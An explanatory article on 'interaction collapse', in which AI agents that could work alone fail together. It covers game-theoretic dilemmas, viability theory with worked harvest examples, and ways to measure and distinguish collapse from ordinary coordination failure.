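# Interaction collapse: how AI agents that work alone can fail together over long runs

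## What interaction collapse means

Interaction collapse happens when AI agents that can keep working alone, or with different agents, lose that ability by interacting with one another and cannot regain it without outside help. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case in which 11 coding agents were started at once on April 15, 2026, all using one account with a model provider. Three of the agents stopped partway through their work because of connection errors, although the provider could have served all 11 one after another.

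Each dead agent had already used about 45,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Agyemang and colleagues think that starting the agents five seconds apart would have saved all of them. That is a judgement about a single incident, but their tests with simulated agents point the same way. Against a simulated server that accepted 50 requests a minute, a group of five agents had no failures, and in a group of 10 every agent failed. The agents were the same in both groups. (The simulated agents stop at the first error they cannot get past, because their programmers built them to. So the test bears on crowding, and leaves open how often a real agent would recover.)

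### Agents, goals and equilibrium

An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that consist of a large language model plus software that gives it tools, memory and ways to communicate, so that it can carry out tasks by itself. Most of the agents discussed here are of this kind. An agent's goal may be a job from a user, such as writing a set of test scripts, or a standing aim, such as making a profit.

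The horizon is the number of steps, rounds or days over which someone observes the run. A short horizon can miss failures that appear only later. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of agents on tasks of increasing length, places an agent's breaking point in the region where its success rate starts to fall steeply and its errors shift from ones it could have repaired to ones that derail the whole attempt. This region varies with the agent and the kind of task.

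An action is locally rational if it is best for the agent taking it, given what that agent knows and what the others are doing. Such an action can still hurt the group, including the agent that took it. Suppose two agents send jobs to one service, and each can either pace its requests or flood the service with repeated ones. The invented numbers below show how many jobs the service accepts per hour from each agent, with agent A's listed first.

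| | B paces | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A floods** | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

Flooding is better for A whatever B does. It gets A 8 jobs rather than 6 if B paces, and 2 rather than 1 if B floods. The same is true for B, so both flood, and each gets 2 jobs instead of the 6 it would get if both paced. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent can do better by changing only its own action. The situation is a social dilemma, meaning that each agent gains by an action that leaves all of them worse off if all take it. This two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma. Reid and colleagues expect this sort of trouble even where one organisation configures every agent, since agents that sensibly pursue separate objectives can still produce a poor result together.

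If the two agents meet repeatedly with no known last round, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Mutual pacing can then also be an equilibrium, provided that the agents care enough about later rounds. If they know which round is last, both flood in it, because there is no later round in which the other could respond. Pacing in the round before therefore can't secure restraint in the last one, so both flood there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Agents built on the same model may have a further problem because they tend to act alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the agents could talk to one another, yet they all settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which ruined their total reward. In another Anthropic experiment, agents flooded a shared job queue,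 much as the table would predict.

### Uses of the term

The phrase "interaction collapse" has no settled meaning. *On the Embedding Collapse when Scaling up Recommendation Models* (2023) presents an "interaction-collapse theory", but it concerns models that recommend products or videos, not agents. When such a model combines features of its data, features that carry little information degrade what the model learns about the others.

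The phrase "interaction collapse" appeared in 2026 in work on reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm strengthens whatever earned reward. *PyVision-RL* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for models that learn to make fewer tool calls and do less reasoning over several turns. *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a preprint three weeks older, uses it more narrowly for models that reason at length internally and then run a trivial piece of code to check an answer they already have. *PyVision-RL* attributes the collapse to weak incentives and the unstable selection of attempts to learn from, while *ASTER* attributes it to the worked examples on which developers train a model beforehand. In two existing sets examined in *ASTER*, most examples contained only one or two tool calls.

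The usual explanation is that when only the final answer is rewarded, a short answer without tools can score as well as a long one with them, and it has fewer steps that can go wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave 1 point for a correct answer plus 0.1 for each tool call made along the way, and nothing for a wrong answer. When they removed the bonus, tool calls fell quickly and stayed low. But incentives may not fully explain the collapse, since Zhang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers that had used a tool, and tool use rose at first and then often sank back into shallow checking. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) call the effect tool-use collapse and offer the idea that models learn to prefer the shorter path only as a hypothesis. In their training runs, the share of attempts that used a tool fell to about 2% while accuracy on questions about spatial relations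 rose to 59.2%. Other models fare much worse. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026), tool calls per question dropped from three to one within 50 training steps, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from about 40% to zero.

All of this concerns what one model learns to do with its tools. It can happen without a second agent, and the model may even become more accurate. The failure of agents that interact with each other is a separate subject, and results about one are not evidence about the other.

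Several works on long-running agents come closer to that failure, using "collapse" and "viability" to describe a loss of the ability to continue. In a preprint on "viability horizons", Jonah Brent defines collapse as a failure to sustain a coherent system history under irreversible updates, and says it can happen without an earlier drop in performance. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for running societies of agents over 15 days, defines a society as collapsed if, before the 15 days end, fewer than half of its starting agents are operational. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) studies mathematical models of agents that can die, and calls the states in which every agent present is within its survival limits the "domain of interaction".

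However, the number of agents left doesn't show why the others were lost. A society of ten agents can shrink to four because the agents fight, or because six of them would have run out of money in any setting.

### A working definition

The definition at the head of this section is a synthesis of these uses, and none of the works above states it in that form. It has three parts:

- the agent is viable alone or in other company;
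- it is not viable in this interaction;
- once it has ceased to be viable, it cannot return without outside help.

An agent is viable while it meets its viability limits, the conditions for it to keep existing or keep doing its job.

The definition requires agents to be viable elsewhere because some would have failed anyway. An agent with a bug that crashes it after an hour will also crash when working with ten other agents, but they didn't cause the crash. Researchers can check for this with a solo baseline, running the same agent on the same task without the others. The definition includes "or in other company" because a solo baseline makes no sense for some jobs. An agent that reviews other agents' code has nothing to do alone, so the fair comparison is with a smaller or different team.

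An agent is no longer viable in this interaction when it falls below a limit and cannot carry on, which is worse than performing badly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users everyday shared tasks, such as a group food order. Group outcomes were worse in all four environments when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. These worse outcomes do not show that any agent lost the ability to carry on. Without such a loss, the result counts as ordinary coordination failure, which needs separate tests to distinguish it from collapse.

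The payoff table shows how small the difference may be between collapse and poor performance that agents can recover from. Suppose each agent has a contract that ends permanently if it gets fewer than three jobs accepted in an hour, a minimum either agent could easily meet if it had the service to itself. Both agents lose their contracts if they both flood the service, but would have kept them if they had both paced their requests. If the minimum were one job an hour, the same choices would leave both agents doing poorly but still in business and able to change course in the next hour.

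A computing experiment illustrates the last part, no return without outside help. *Inside the Trap* (Valse and Jannesari, 2026) studied a server that runs a language model for many agent sessions at once. While an agent waits for a tool to finish, the server caches the work it has already done on that session. When the session resumes, the server has to process only the new text, which is 551 tokens in this set-up, instead of about 11,100 if the cached work is gone. The experiment added a burst of 200 extra sessions within a minute. These pushed the waiting sessions' work out of the cache, so the server had to process those sessions from scratch when they resumed. That lengthened the queue, and the longer delays left more time for the next session's cached work to be pushed out too.

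In all 30 runs with a burst, the cache was useless until the end of the run, about two hours later. In matched runs without a burst, the server handled the same load. When Valse and Jannesari capped the number of sessions in progress from outside, the server recovered in all nine attempts and stayed healthy after they lifted the cap. The sessions were synthetic traffic, with no agents making choices, so these results are evidence only for the lock-in. The lock-in also depends on the server's rules, since four of nine trapped runs recovered unaided under a different queueing order.

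Outside help is a change that the agents cannot make themselves, such as a cap set by an operator, a restart or a new grant of money. If one agent persuades the others to slow down and the group recovers, there was no collapse, because the group recovered without outside help. The coding agents in the *HiveMind* incident could not recover on their own. Agyemang and colleagues observe that an agent typically cannot recover when a request fails mid-session, because a restart loses the context it has built up.

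### Existence, function and limits set in advance

Viability may concern existence or function. Limits on existence include energy in a simulated world, money in an account, and membership of a group that can expel its members. A limit on function is a standard the agent must still be able to meet, such as answering requests, merging code or keeping a shop stocked. An agent can stop functioning and still exist. *Emergence World* has a separate category, "dysfunction without governance", for societies in which every agent survives and few break the rules, but nobody votes on the available proposals and the agents' actions remain uncoordinated. Such a society has collapsed in function if its job was to govern itself and the agents cannot resume that job.

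Researchers have to name the limits before the run, or they can call any bad result a collapse. In the server experiment, the choice of limits affected which runs counted as collapses. A trapped server still finished sessions, in one run at 2.4 times the rate Valse and Jannesari measured with the cache off, so researchers using a limit on completed sessions might have judged it healthy. Valse and Jannesari fixed their rule in advance, and one of its conditions was that the backlog grow at a certain pace. Under that rule 23 of the 30 runs were trapped, but all 30 were if a run counts as trapped whenever the cache is doing nothing.

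The time horizon also needs to be set in advance. *Theory of Scene* (2026) includes 120-round runs of GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents harvest a shared resource such as a stock of fish. Agents that used the paper's own method kept the stock full until the final rounds and then emptied it. The end date was fixed and known, and leftover fish were worth nothing. Agents that used two rival methods emptied their stock earlier. The paper treats the late emptying as optimal play and the early emptying as collapse. That is fair if the limit only requires that there be fish to catch for as long as the game lasts, but all three methods failed if it requires a living stock at the end of round 120.

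## The mathematics of surviving together

A group of agents can last only if there are states in which every agent is within its viability limits and the agents can remain in such states. The second condition is much harder to check. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics with roots in the study of single organisms, deals with it.

### From essential variables to the viability kernel

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called the quantities that an organism must keep within bounds to stay alive "essential variables". One of his examples is blood sugar. The tissues starve if it falls below about 0.06 per cent, and other harm follows if it rises above about 0.18 per cent. Adrenaline and appetite raise the level when it falls, while insulin and the kidneys lower it when it rises. Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within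 their limits.

He also saw that the stability of separate systems does not determine whether they will be stable once joined. Two stable systems may form an unstable whole, and two unstable systems may form a stable one. The same pair can even be stable or unstable depending on how they are joined.

In *Viability Theory*, Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011) date the modern theory to 1976, when it began as a mathematical translation of the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. "Chance" became a rule that allows several next moves from each state, and "necessity" became a set of states the system must never leave.

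The central object of the theory is the viability kernel, which contains every state from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. From any state outside the kernel, every course of action eventually breaks a limit. In *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021) give the example of a lake that receives phosphorus from farms. In some states outside the kernel, the water is still clear, but even the fastest cut in phosphorus that the farmers will accept comes too late to keep it that way.

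A smaller example shows how to find a kernel. Suppose a stock holds at most 20 units. In each round an agent harvests from it, and whatever remains then doubles, up to the cap:

next stock = 2 × (stock − harvest), or 20 if that is less.

The agent needs 6 units in every round and dies if it gets fewer in any round. From a full stock of 20 it takes 6 and leaves 14, which grows back to 20, so it can continue forever. From 12 it takes 6 and leaves 6, which doubles to 12 again. From 11, the stock before each harvest is 11, 10, 8 and then 4, at which point the agent dies. The kernel therefore consists of all stocks from 12 to 20. With a stock between 6 and 12, the agent can still feed itself in the current round but can't avoid dying in a later one.

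*Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), a work on harvested stocks, approximates the kernel from above by finding the states that allow survival up to a given time, then extending that time. In our example, the agent needs a stock of 6 to get through one harvest, 9 for two, 10.5 for three and 11.25 for four, and the requirement approaches 12 as the number of harvests grows. A finite run therefore makes the kernel look larger than it is. Someone who watched only three harvests from a stock of 11 would see the agent meet its need every time, but it would fail at the fourth.

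### How one death decides another

*Viability Space Decomposition*, by the cognitive scientists Connor McShaffrey and Randall Beer, examines what will happen to agents whose behaviour is already fixed, whereas the kernel concerns what agents could do. Their agents are simple model cells whose chemistry follows differential equations, so the starting state determines everything that happens afterwards. McShaffrey and Beer know of no earlier framework of this kind that dealt with the survival of more than one agent.

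A single point in a space of possible states represents the whole system, meaning all the agents and their environment. An agent's viability region is the set of points at which that agent is within its limits. The domain of interaction is the intersection of these regions. If the system is at a point in this domain, every agent is within its limits at that moment, but may not stay within them.

Each point is either asymptotically viable, meaning that the path starting there never leads to a death, or transiently viable, meaning that it does. An agent dies when the system reaches the boundary of that agent's region while moving outward, but not when the path only touches the boundary and turns back. The condition for death at a boundary point x is F(x) · n(x) > 0, where F(x) is the system's velocity at x and n(x) is the outward direction.

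A system can die on its way to a healthy equilibrium, even when the equilibrium itself is within the system's limits. In McShaffrey and Beer's model of a single cell, the cell bursts if the total concentration of its two chemicals exceeds 20. Some paths would end at a healthy equilibrium of about 18.5, but they cross 20 on the way, so the cell dies before reaching it.

When an agent dies, a "collapse function" removes its variables from the model. The survivors carry on from the values they had at that moment, under new equations that no longer include the dead agent's influence. (The function applies to every death, including that of an agent that would have died in any company, so "collapse" is a broader term here than "interaction collapse".)

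The model with two cells shows why that moment matters. Each cell has one chemical and lives while its concentration is between 0.1 and 10. Cell 2 gives off a byproduct that stimulates production in cell 1, and cell 1 gives off one that inhibits production in cell 2. The cells fare very differently alone:

| | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| **Cell 1** | runs down if it starts below 2.49, bursts if it starts above | can settle at 7.17 |
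| **Cell 2** | runs down if it starts below 3.15, settles at 8.77 if it starts above | can settle at 4.71 |

Cell 1 cannot last without cell 2, so the pair is an example of what Ashby described as a stable whole with an unstable part. If cell 2 dies first, cell 1 always dies too, by either starving or bursting.

If cell 1 dies first, cell 2's survival depends on whether its concentration is above or below 3.15 when cell 1 disappears. McShaffrey and Beer run the equations backward from the point where cell 1 dies with cell 2 at exactly 3.15. This traces a curve, which they call a collapse manifold, through the domain of interaction. While both cells are still alive, the curve separates the starting points from which cell 2 will outlive cell 1 from those that lead to both dying.

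The model also contains interaction collapse as defined earlier. Because cell 1 inhibits cell 2, the curve lies slightly above 3.15. Cell 2 can therefore start at a level from which it would recover alone, but cell 1's inhibition can leave it below 3.15 by the time cell 1 dies. Cell 2 then cannot recover, even though the inhibition has ended.

Simulation alone can miss such cases. McShaffrey and Beer simulated a third model, a cell that moves between two food sources, from a million starting points in each of nine slices of the space. Using geometry, they found two thin fatal regions that did not appear in any of the slices.

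### Two agents and one stock

Now two agents share the stock of 20, and each needs 6 per round. Either could live on it forever alone, but together they take 12 per round.

| Round | Stock before harvest | Harvest | Left over | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 needed | | |

In the third round the stock can't meet both agents' needs. One agent may still get its 6 units, but the 2 left over double to only 4, so that agent dies in the next round.

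Neither agent was greedy, since each took exactly what it needed. The stock would have to be at least 24 to hold steady under their combined harvest of 12, because the harvest would leave 12, which would double back to 24. The cap is 20, so the kernel for the pair is empty. Each agent's own kernel runs from 12 to 20, but this complete overlap is misleading because each kernel is calculated as if nobody else were harvesting.

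Alvarez and colleagues prove that overlapping kernels can fail for another reason. In their lake example, a mayor and a farmers' representative agree on the limits and the available measures but have different models of how the lake responds. Some states are in both kernels, but under the mayor's model the only safe measure leads out of the overlap. The two agents at the stock fail without any such disagreement.

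Whether the second agent survives depends on the stock when the first one leaves. If the first leaves when the stock is 16, before the second harvest, the other takes 6, the remaining 10 double to 20, and it can continue indefinitely. If the first leaves when the stock is 8, the other takes 6, the remaining 2 double to 4, and the second agent dies too. The threshold is 12, the edge of the lone agent's kernel, which plays the same role as 3.15 in cell 2.

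We can trace the line backward as in the cell model. One joint harvest reduces a stock of 18 to exactly 12. If the stock starts at 18 or more, the two agents can harvest together once and still leave enough for one of them to survive alone, but if it starts lower, one of them has to leave before the first joint harvest.

A stock of 16 can still meet both agents' needs, so an agent that leaves then isn't starving. It must have moved elsewhere or been removed, as in agent societies that expel members by vote. Waiting for one agent to starve doesn't save the other, because with equal needs the first agent goes short only when the stock is below 12, and by then the stock is too low for a lone survivor to last.

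When the agents' needs are unequal, however, the order of turns can decide whether one agent survives or neither does. Suppose agent A needs 8 and agent B needs 4, and an agent that can't get its full need takes nothing. Each could survive alone, but together they still take 12 per round, so the stock again goes from 20 to 16 to 8. If B harvests first in the third round, it takes 4 and A dies. The remaining 4 double to 8, and B can repeat this forever. If A harvests first, it takes all 8, so B dies at once and A dies in the next round.

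### Unavoidable and avoidable collapse

Collapse is unavoidable if nothing the agents could do together would keep them all viable. In viability theory terms, such a run starts outside the group's viability kernel. This is true of two agents that need 6 each, however well they communicate and however much they care about each other's survival.

If each agent instead needs only 4, the pair can take 8 from a full stock of 20 and leave 12, which grows back to 20, so joint survival is feasible. The kernel for the pair now runs from 16 to 20, since taking 8 from 16 leaves 8, which doubles to 16. From a full stock, the agents can collapse only if they take more than they need. If they keep taking 6 each, the stock again falls from 20 to 16 and then to 8. They can then meet both needs once more, but doing so empties the stock. This collapse is avoidable because some joint conduct, such as taking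 4 each from the start, would have kept both agents viable.

The agents have some room for error, but it shrinks as the stock falls. To stay in the kernel they must leave at least 8 units, so they can take at most 12 from a stock of 20, 10 from a stock of 18 and 8 from a stock of 16. One round of taking 6 each from a stock of 20 is therefore harmless if they return to 4 each straight afterwards. But the stock is then 16, which leaves no room for further error. If one agent takes 5 and the other 4 in the next round, the stock falls to 14, then 12, 8 and 0, even if both take only 4 from then on.

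The number of agents matters as much as their restraint. This stock can supply at most 10 units a round indefinitely, which is enough for two agents that need 4 each. A third agent with the same need raises the total to 12, which makes collapse unavoidable.

Whether collapse is avoidable depends on the starting state, the limits, the actions open to the agents and the horizon:

- Two agents with a need of 4 face unavoidable collapse if they start with a stock of 14, even though they could have lasted from 16.
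- Two agents with a need of 6 could take turns and last for ever if each could survive on one harvest every second round.
- The same two agents, with no such allowance, get through a run of two rounds without any collapse.

Whether a collapse is avoidable should be judged from the start of the run. Otherwise every avoidable collapse would become unavoidable just before the end, when the agents have run out of options.

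Agents may also fail to avoid an "avoidable" collapse. The kernel for a pair assumes that the agents can choose their harvests together, which may take a lot of coordination. In an earlier study that Alvarez and colleagues cite, two fishing fleets could both stay viable only if, when necessary, they changed their fishing effort at the same time. The fishery experiments test the separate question of whether agents have an incentive to overharvest.

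A stricter standard is to count only what one agent can secure whatever the others do. Aubin and colleagues distinguish between states from which at least one path stays within the limits and states from which every path does. If either agent can empty the stock at will, no stock passes the second test. Guaranteed viability is an intermediate condition that requires a way of acting that works against every disturbance in a stated range. Alvarez and colleagues use it to find lake policies that are safe under each member's model.

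The same idea applies when the disturbance is another agent's harvest. Suppose each agent needs 4 a round and a rule prevents any agent from taking more than 6. If the stock starts full at 20, an agent that always takes 4 is safe, because the two agents together take at most 10 and the remaining 10 double to 20. If the rule allows 7, the agent is no longer guaranteed to be safe. The stock can fall from 20 to 18, then 14, then 6, and at 6 the other agent can take so much that fewer than 4 remain. A tight enough limit on each agent can therefore replace some of the coordination.

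### Applying the mathematics to software agents

An agent built on a language model isn't a cell with a few chemicals, so the results carry over only under some assumptions.

The state must include everything that affects what can happen next. In the harvest example, this is the stock and the list of living agents. For a software agent, it may also include the agent's notes, the text the model is working from, its account balance and the messages on their way to it. If researchers omit something important, two runs that seem to be in the same state can end differently, and any boundary they draw between safe and fatal states will be unreliable.

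Software agents also act in steps, so they can cross a limit without ever being at it. For example, a stock shared by two agents can go from 16 to 8 without ever being at 12. A cell's chemistry, by contrast, changes continuously, so the cell must reach a limit before crossing it. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) points out that continuous-time results mostly rest on what happens at the edge of the permitted set, and that this no longer holds in discrete time.

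Whether time is continuous or moves in steps can make a drastic difference, as *Viability and Capturability* (Aubin et al., 2011) shows with a standard equation for population growth. In continuous time, a population that starts between 0 and 1 stays there at any growth rate r of zero or more. In the step-by-step version, each value x is followed by r × x × (1 − x). If r is above 4, only a fractal dust of starting points stays between 0 and 1 forever, and a population that starts anywhere else eventually leaves that range.

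Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which adds another complication. McShaffrey and Beer note that noise makes every state only transiently viable, because a run of bad luck will eventually push the system over a limit. It is then more useful to ask how long an agent can expect to last from a given state. Early work with low to moderate noise suggests that the sharp boundaries become fuzzy bands, across which the expected lifetime changes steeply. Claims about software agents should therefore give a survival rate over a stated horizon instead of saying that the agents can survive for ever.

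The collapse function also assumes that a dead agent stays dead, but an operator can restart a program. Researchers can keep the assumption by counting a restart as outside help, but they must still check whether an agent that has fallen below a limit on its function could recover without a restart. Viability theory offers the capture basin for this check. The basin contains every state from which some course of action reaches a chosen target in finite time while respecting any constraints on the way. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) notes that if the system can remain in the target forever, every state in the basin also has a viable course of action.

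A stopped program may also leave something behind, such as a half-written file or a lock that prevents others from using a database. McShaffrey and Beer's framework can represent this, because the collapse function can change the environment as well as remove the agent. Large numbers of agents are harder to handle, because each combination of living agents needs its own analysis. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. If all the agents follow the same rules, it may be enough to track only how many are alive.

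Marín and Chaudhary (2026) have already applied the viability kernel to language-model agents in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, but they have not yet tested the approach empirically. They propose a controller that can tighten the restrictions on an agent or, as a last resort, stop it. They prove that the controller always has a permitted action, but the proof counts stopping the agent as one. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, but stopping the agent is a failure if the aim is to keep it working. They present survival without that last resort only as a hypothesis.

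Their controller also extends an agent's recent trend in a straight line to forecast when the agent will cross a limit, and checks whether the line still fits. The stock example shows why this check matters. After readings of 20 and 16, a straight line predicts 12 for the third round, just enough for two agents that need 6 each, but the actual stock is 8.

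## How collapse is measured and told apart from ordinary coordination failure

Researchers usually judge a group of agents by a few numbers from finished runs, such as the share of runs that survive or the agents' total earnings. These numbers can show that a group failed, but to learn whether interaction caused the failure and whether the agents could have avoided it, researchers have to compare those runs with others that differ in only one way.

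### Survival rates and survival curves

GovSim, the harvesting simulation mentioned earlier, comes from Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, and later work has reused its measures. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that cap, and if the stock falls below 5 tons nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months. Survival time is the number of months for which the stock stays above 5 tons, and the survival rate is:

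survival rate = runs that last all 12 months / all runs

Both measures describe the lake. The fishers cannot starve, so a run counts as a success even if one of them catches everything.

When agents can die one by one, researchers must also decide how many have to survive for a run to count as a success. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, adds starvation to the fishery. Each of five agents needs seven units a round, and an agent that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings is permanently removed. Rehm reports a strict survival rate, the share of runs that reach the end without any agent starving, and a loose rate, the share that end with at least one agent left. In a version where the lake cannot feed all five, groups without the power to make laws scored 0% on the strict rate and 20% on the loose one.

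The strict rate falls as groups grow, even if the agents have no effect on each other. If each of five independent agents has a 90% chance of surviving, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A fair comparison with a solo baseline therefore either uses the group's survival rate per agent or raises the solo rate to the power of the group's size.

Even the strict rate can cover very different outcomes, because agents in some of Rehm's groups can vote to expel a member, and an expelled agent does not count as starved. Giving the agents extended reasoning and stocking the treasury in advance each brought the strict rate to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40. In the 11 runs counted with extended reasoning, every group had expelled members, while 10 of the 11 groups counted with the stocked treasury still had all five.

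A survival curve adds the timing. It plots S(t), the share of runs still viable after round t. The standard estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, multiplies the shares that get through each round:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here n is the number of runs under observation when a round begins, and d is the number that fail during that round. A run that is still viable when observation ends is "censored", meaning it counts in n only until then.

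Suppose two of ten runs fail in round 4, an outage at the model provider cuts one short in round 6, and two more fail in round 9. The estimated survival rate after round 9 is 8/10 × 5/7, or 57%. Counting the interrupted run as a survivor would give 60%, and counting it as a failure would give 50%. The method assumes that interrupted runs were as likely to fail later as the runs that continued. That would be wrong if, for example, struggling agents used more tokens and so hit a spending cap sooner. If every run either fails or reaches the same final round, the estimate is the share that survived.

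In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) drew such curves from 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one point and stop, or keep waiting for two points at the end. The area under the curve up to step 20 is the average number of steps an agent lasted within that limit, and it was 16.47.

Another useful quantity is the hazard, the chance that an agent still going will fail in the next step. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that a constant hazard, where the same fraction of the remaining runs fails at each step, describes how single agents perform as tasks get longer. When agents are using up a shared stock, the hazard should instead stay low for several rounds and then jump. If the jump appears only when agents run together, interaction is a likely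 cause.

The curve does not show whether agents were unable to continue or chose to stop. In the marshmallow game every failure was a choice, so researchers who draw such curves should record why each run ended. An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of the reason. Bogdanov and colleagues found that agents that could see what their peers were doing stopped about as often as isolated ones, although 5% of those that stopped gave their peers' behaviour as the reason.

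### Efficiency, overuse and the price of anarchy

Efficiency compares what a group obtained with what it could have obtained sustainably:

efficiency = total harvest / (rounds in a full run × largest sustainable harvest per round)

The value cannot exceed 1. In GovSim the denominator is 12 × 50, or 600 tons. Agents that empty the lake in the first month catch 100 tons and score 16.7%.

Overuse in GovSim is the share of harvests above the sustainable threshold, which is half the current stock. As printed, the formula compares one agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. If five agents take 20 tons each, they empty a full lake of 100 tons, yet none exceeds the threshold of 50. Comparing each catch with an equal share of the threshold, 10 tons, would count all five as overuse.

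Another approach is to measure the resource itself. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four agents draw on a shared store of electricity that refills fastest when it is half full. Their "reserve gap" is the average shortfall below that level:

reserve gap = average over all rounds of max(0, half-full level − actual level) / half-full level

If the half-full level is 30 kilowatt-hours, a round that ends with 15 in the store adds a gap of 0.5 to the average. The measure covers both how deep the depletion is and how long it lasts. It does not show whether any agent became unable to continue, and in this experiment the public grid supplied whatever the store could not.

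The price of anarchy measures what a group loses when each agent looks after itself:

price of anarchy = best joint welfare / welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium

*Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey, credits the idea of the price of anarchy to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999. In the earlier example of two agents sharing a service, they get 12 accepted jobs an hour in total if both pace their requests, but only 4 if both flood the service, which is the only equilibrium. The price of anarchy is therefore 12/4, or 3. On a road network where travel time rises linearly with traffic, it is at most 4/3.

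*Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks* (2023) pairs the price of anarchy with a more optimistic measure, the price of stability, which divides the best joint welfare by welfare at the best equilibrium. When the two agents meet only once, both ratios are 3. In repeated meetings, steady pacing can also be an equilibrium, in which case the price of stability falls to 1. The price of anarchy stays at 3 because permanent flooding is still an equilibrium. The gap between the two ratios shows how much welfare depends on which equilibrium the agents reach.

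Neither ratio can identify collapse. In that example, the price of anarchy is 3 whether an agent loses its contract below one job an hour or below three, but only the higher minimum puts both agents out of business. A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the group is doing well. In *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024), the ratio is 1 in games where the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute and the group can do no better. If no joint plan can save a group, selfish behavior may not make the outcome any worse. Calculating the price of anarchy also requires dividing by zero when the worst equilibrium has zero welfare, which is a natural score for a group that has collapsed. Finally, agents built on language models may not be playing an equilibrium.

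### Why averages mislead

Consider two groups that could each earn at most 10 points a round for as long as they last. Group A settles into a bad routine and earns 5 points in every round. Group B earns the full 10 until the end of round 9, then runs out of the resource and earns nothing more. Their efficiency depends on when the researchers stop watching:

| Rounds observed | Group A | Group B |
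|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 100% |
| 12 | 50% | 75% |
| 18 | 50% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 25% |

Group A has failed to coordinate, but it can still do better in any later round. Group B has collapsed. Group B has the better average after 12 rounds, and the averages are equal after 18. Survival time distinguishes the groups in any run longer than 9 rounds.

Composite scores raise the same problem. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) combines GovSim's measures into one number, with survival time, survival rate and restraint weighted at a quarter each, and total gain and equality at an eighth each. This makes it easier to compare dozens of conditions, but a middling score could come from a poor group that lasts or a rich one that does not. Readers also need the separate measures and, if possible, the survival curve.

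### Six comparisons that identify collapse

The protocol below combines comparisons from existing work, but no single source uses all of them. Reid and colleagues recommend four baselines for judging groups of agents: single agents, human teams, a theoretical optimum and the system's own past performance. The comparisons in this protocol are narrower, since each checks one part of the definition of collapse or rules out a rival explanation.

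The solo baseline shows whether an agent could have done the task alone. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents one feature each to add to the same program. For the baseline, they gave both features to one agent. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the solo rate, so lack of skill cannot explain the gap. The gap does not show collapse, because agents whose changes clash may still be able to repair them. A baseline for collapse has to record whether the agent can keep working.

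Placing an agent in a group, however, both leaves it less of the resource to itself and gives it partners who act. A matched control separates these effects by giving the agent the same resources as in the group, alongside simulated partners that follow a fixed schedule and do not react. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier, similar experiment that inserts standard partner messages and invented histories of the partner's moves into an agent's prompt.

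The fixed partners should take exactly what they need. Replaying their harvests from a failed run would bring back the behavior that the control is meant to remove. In the earlier example of a stock that doubles up to 20, two agents that need 4 each can survive together indefinitely, but a recorded partner that takes 7 every round would drain the stock. If the agent dies beside partners that take only what they need, there was too little for everyone. If it survives beside them but dies beside live partners, interaction caused the failure.

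Comparisons must also match the amount of computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens, so part of the apparent benefit of teamwork came from extra computation. Extra computation can also explain apparent harm. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), copies of one model discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. In one of two scenarios, their questionnaire answers shifted by 0.92 points more than those of a baseline group that had no discussion. Copies that made the same number of model calls without a partner shifted by 0.69 points more than the baseline. Only the remaining 0.23 points could be attributed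 to interaction, and that difference could be chance (p = 0.14).

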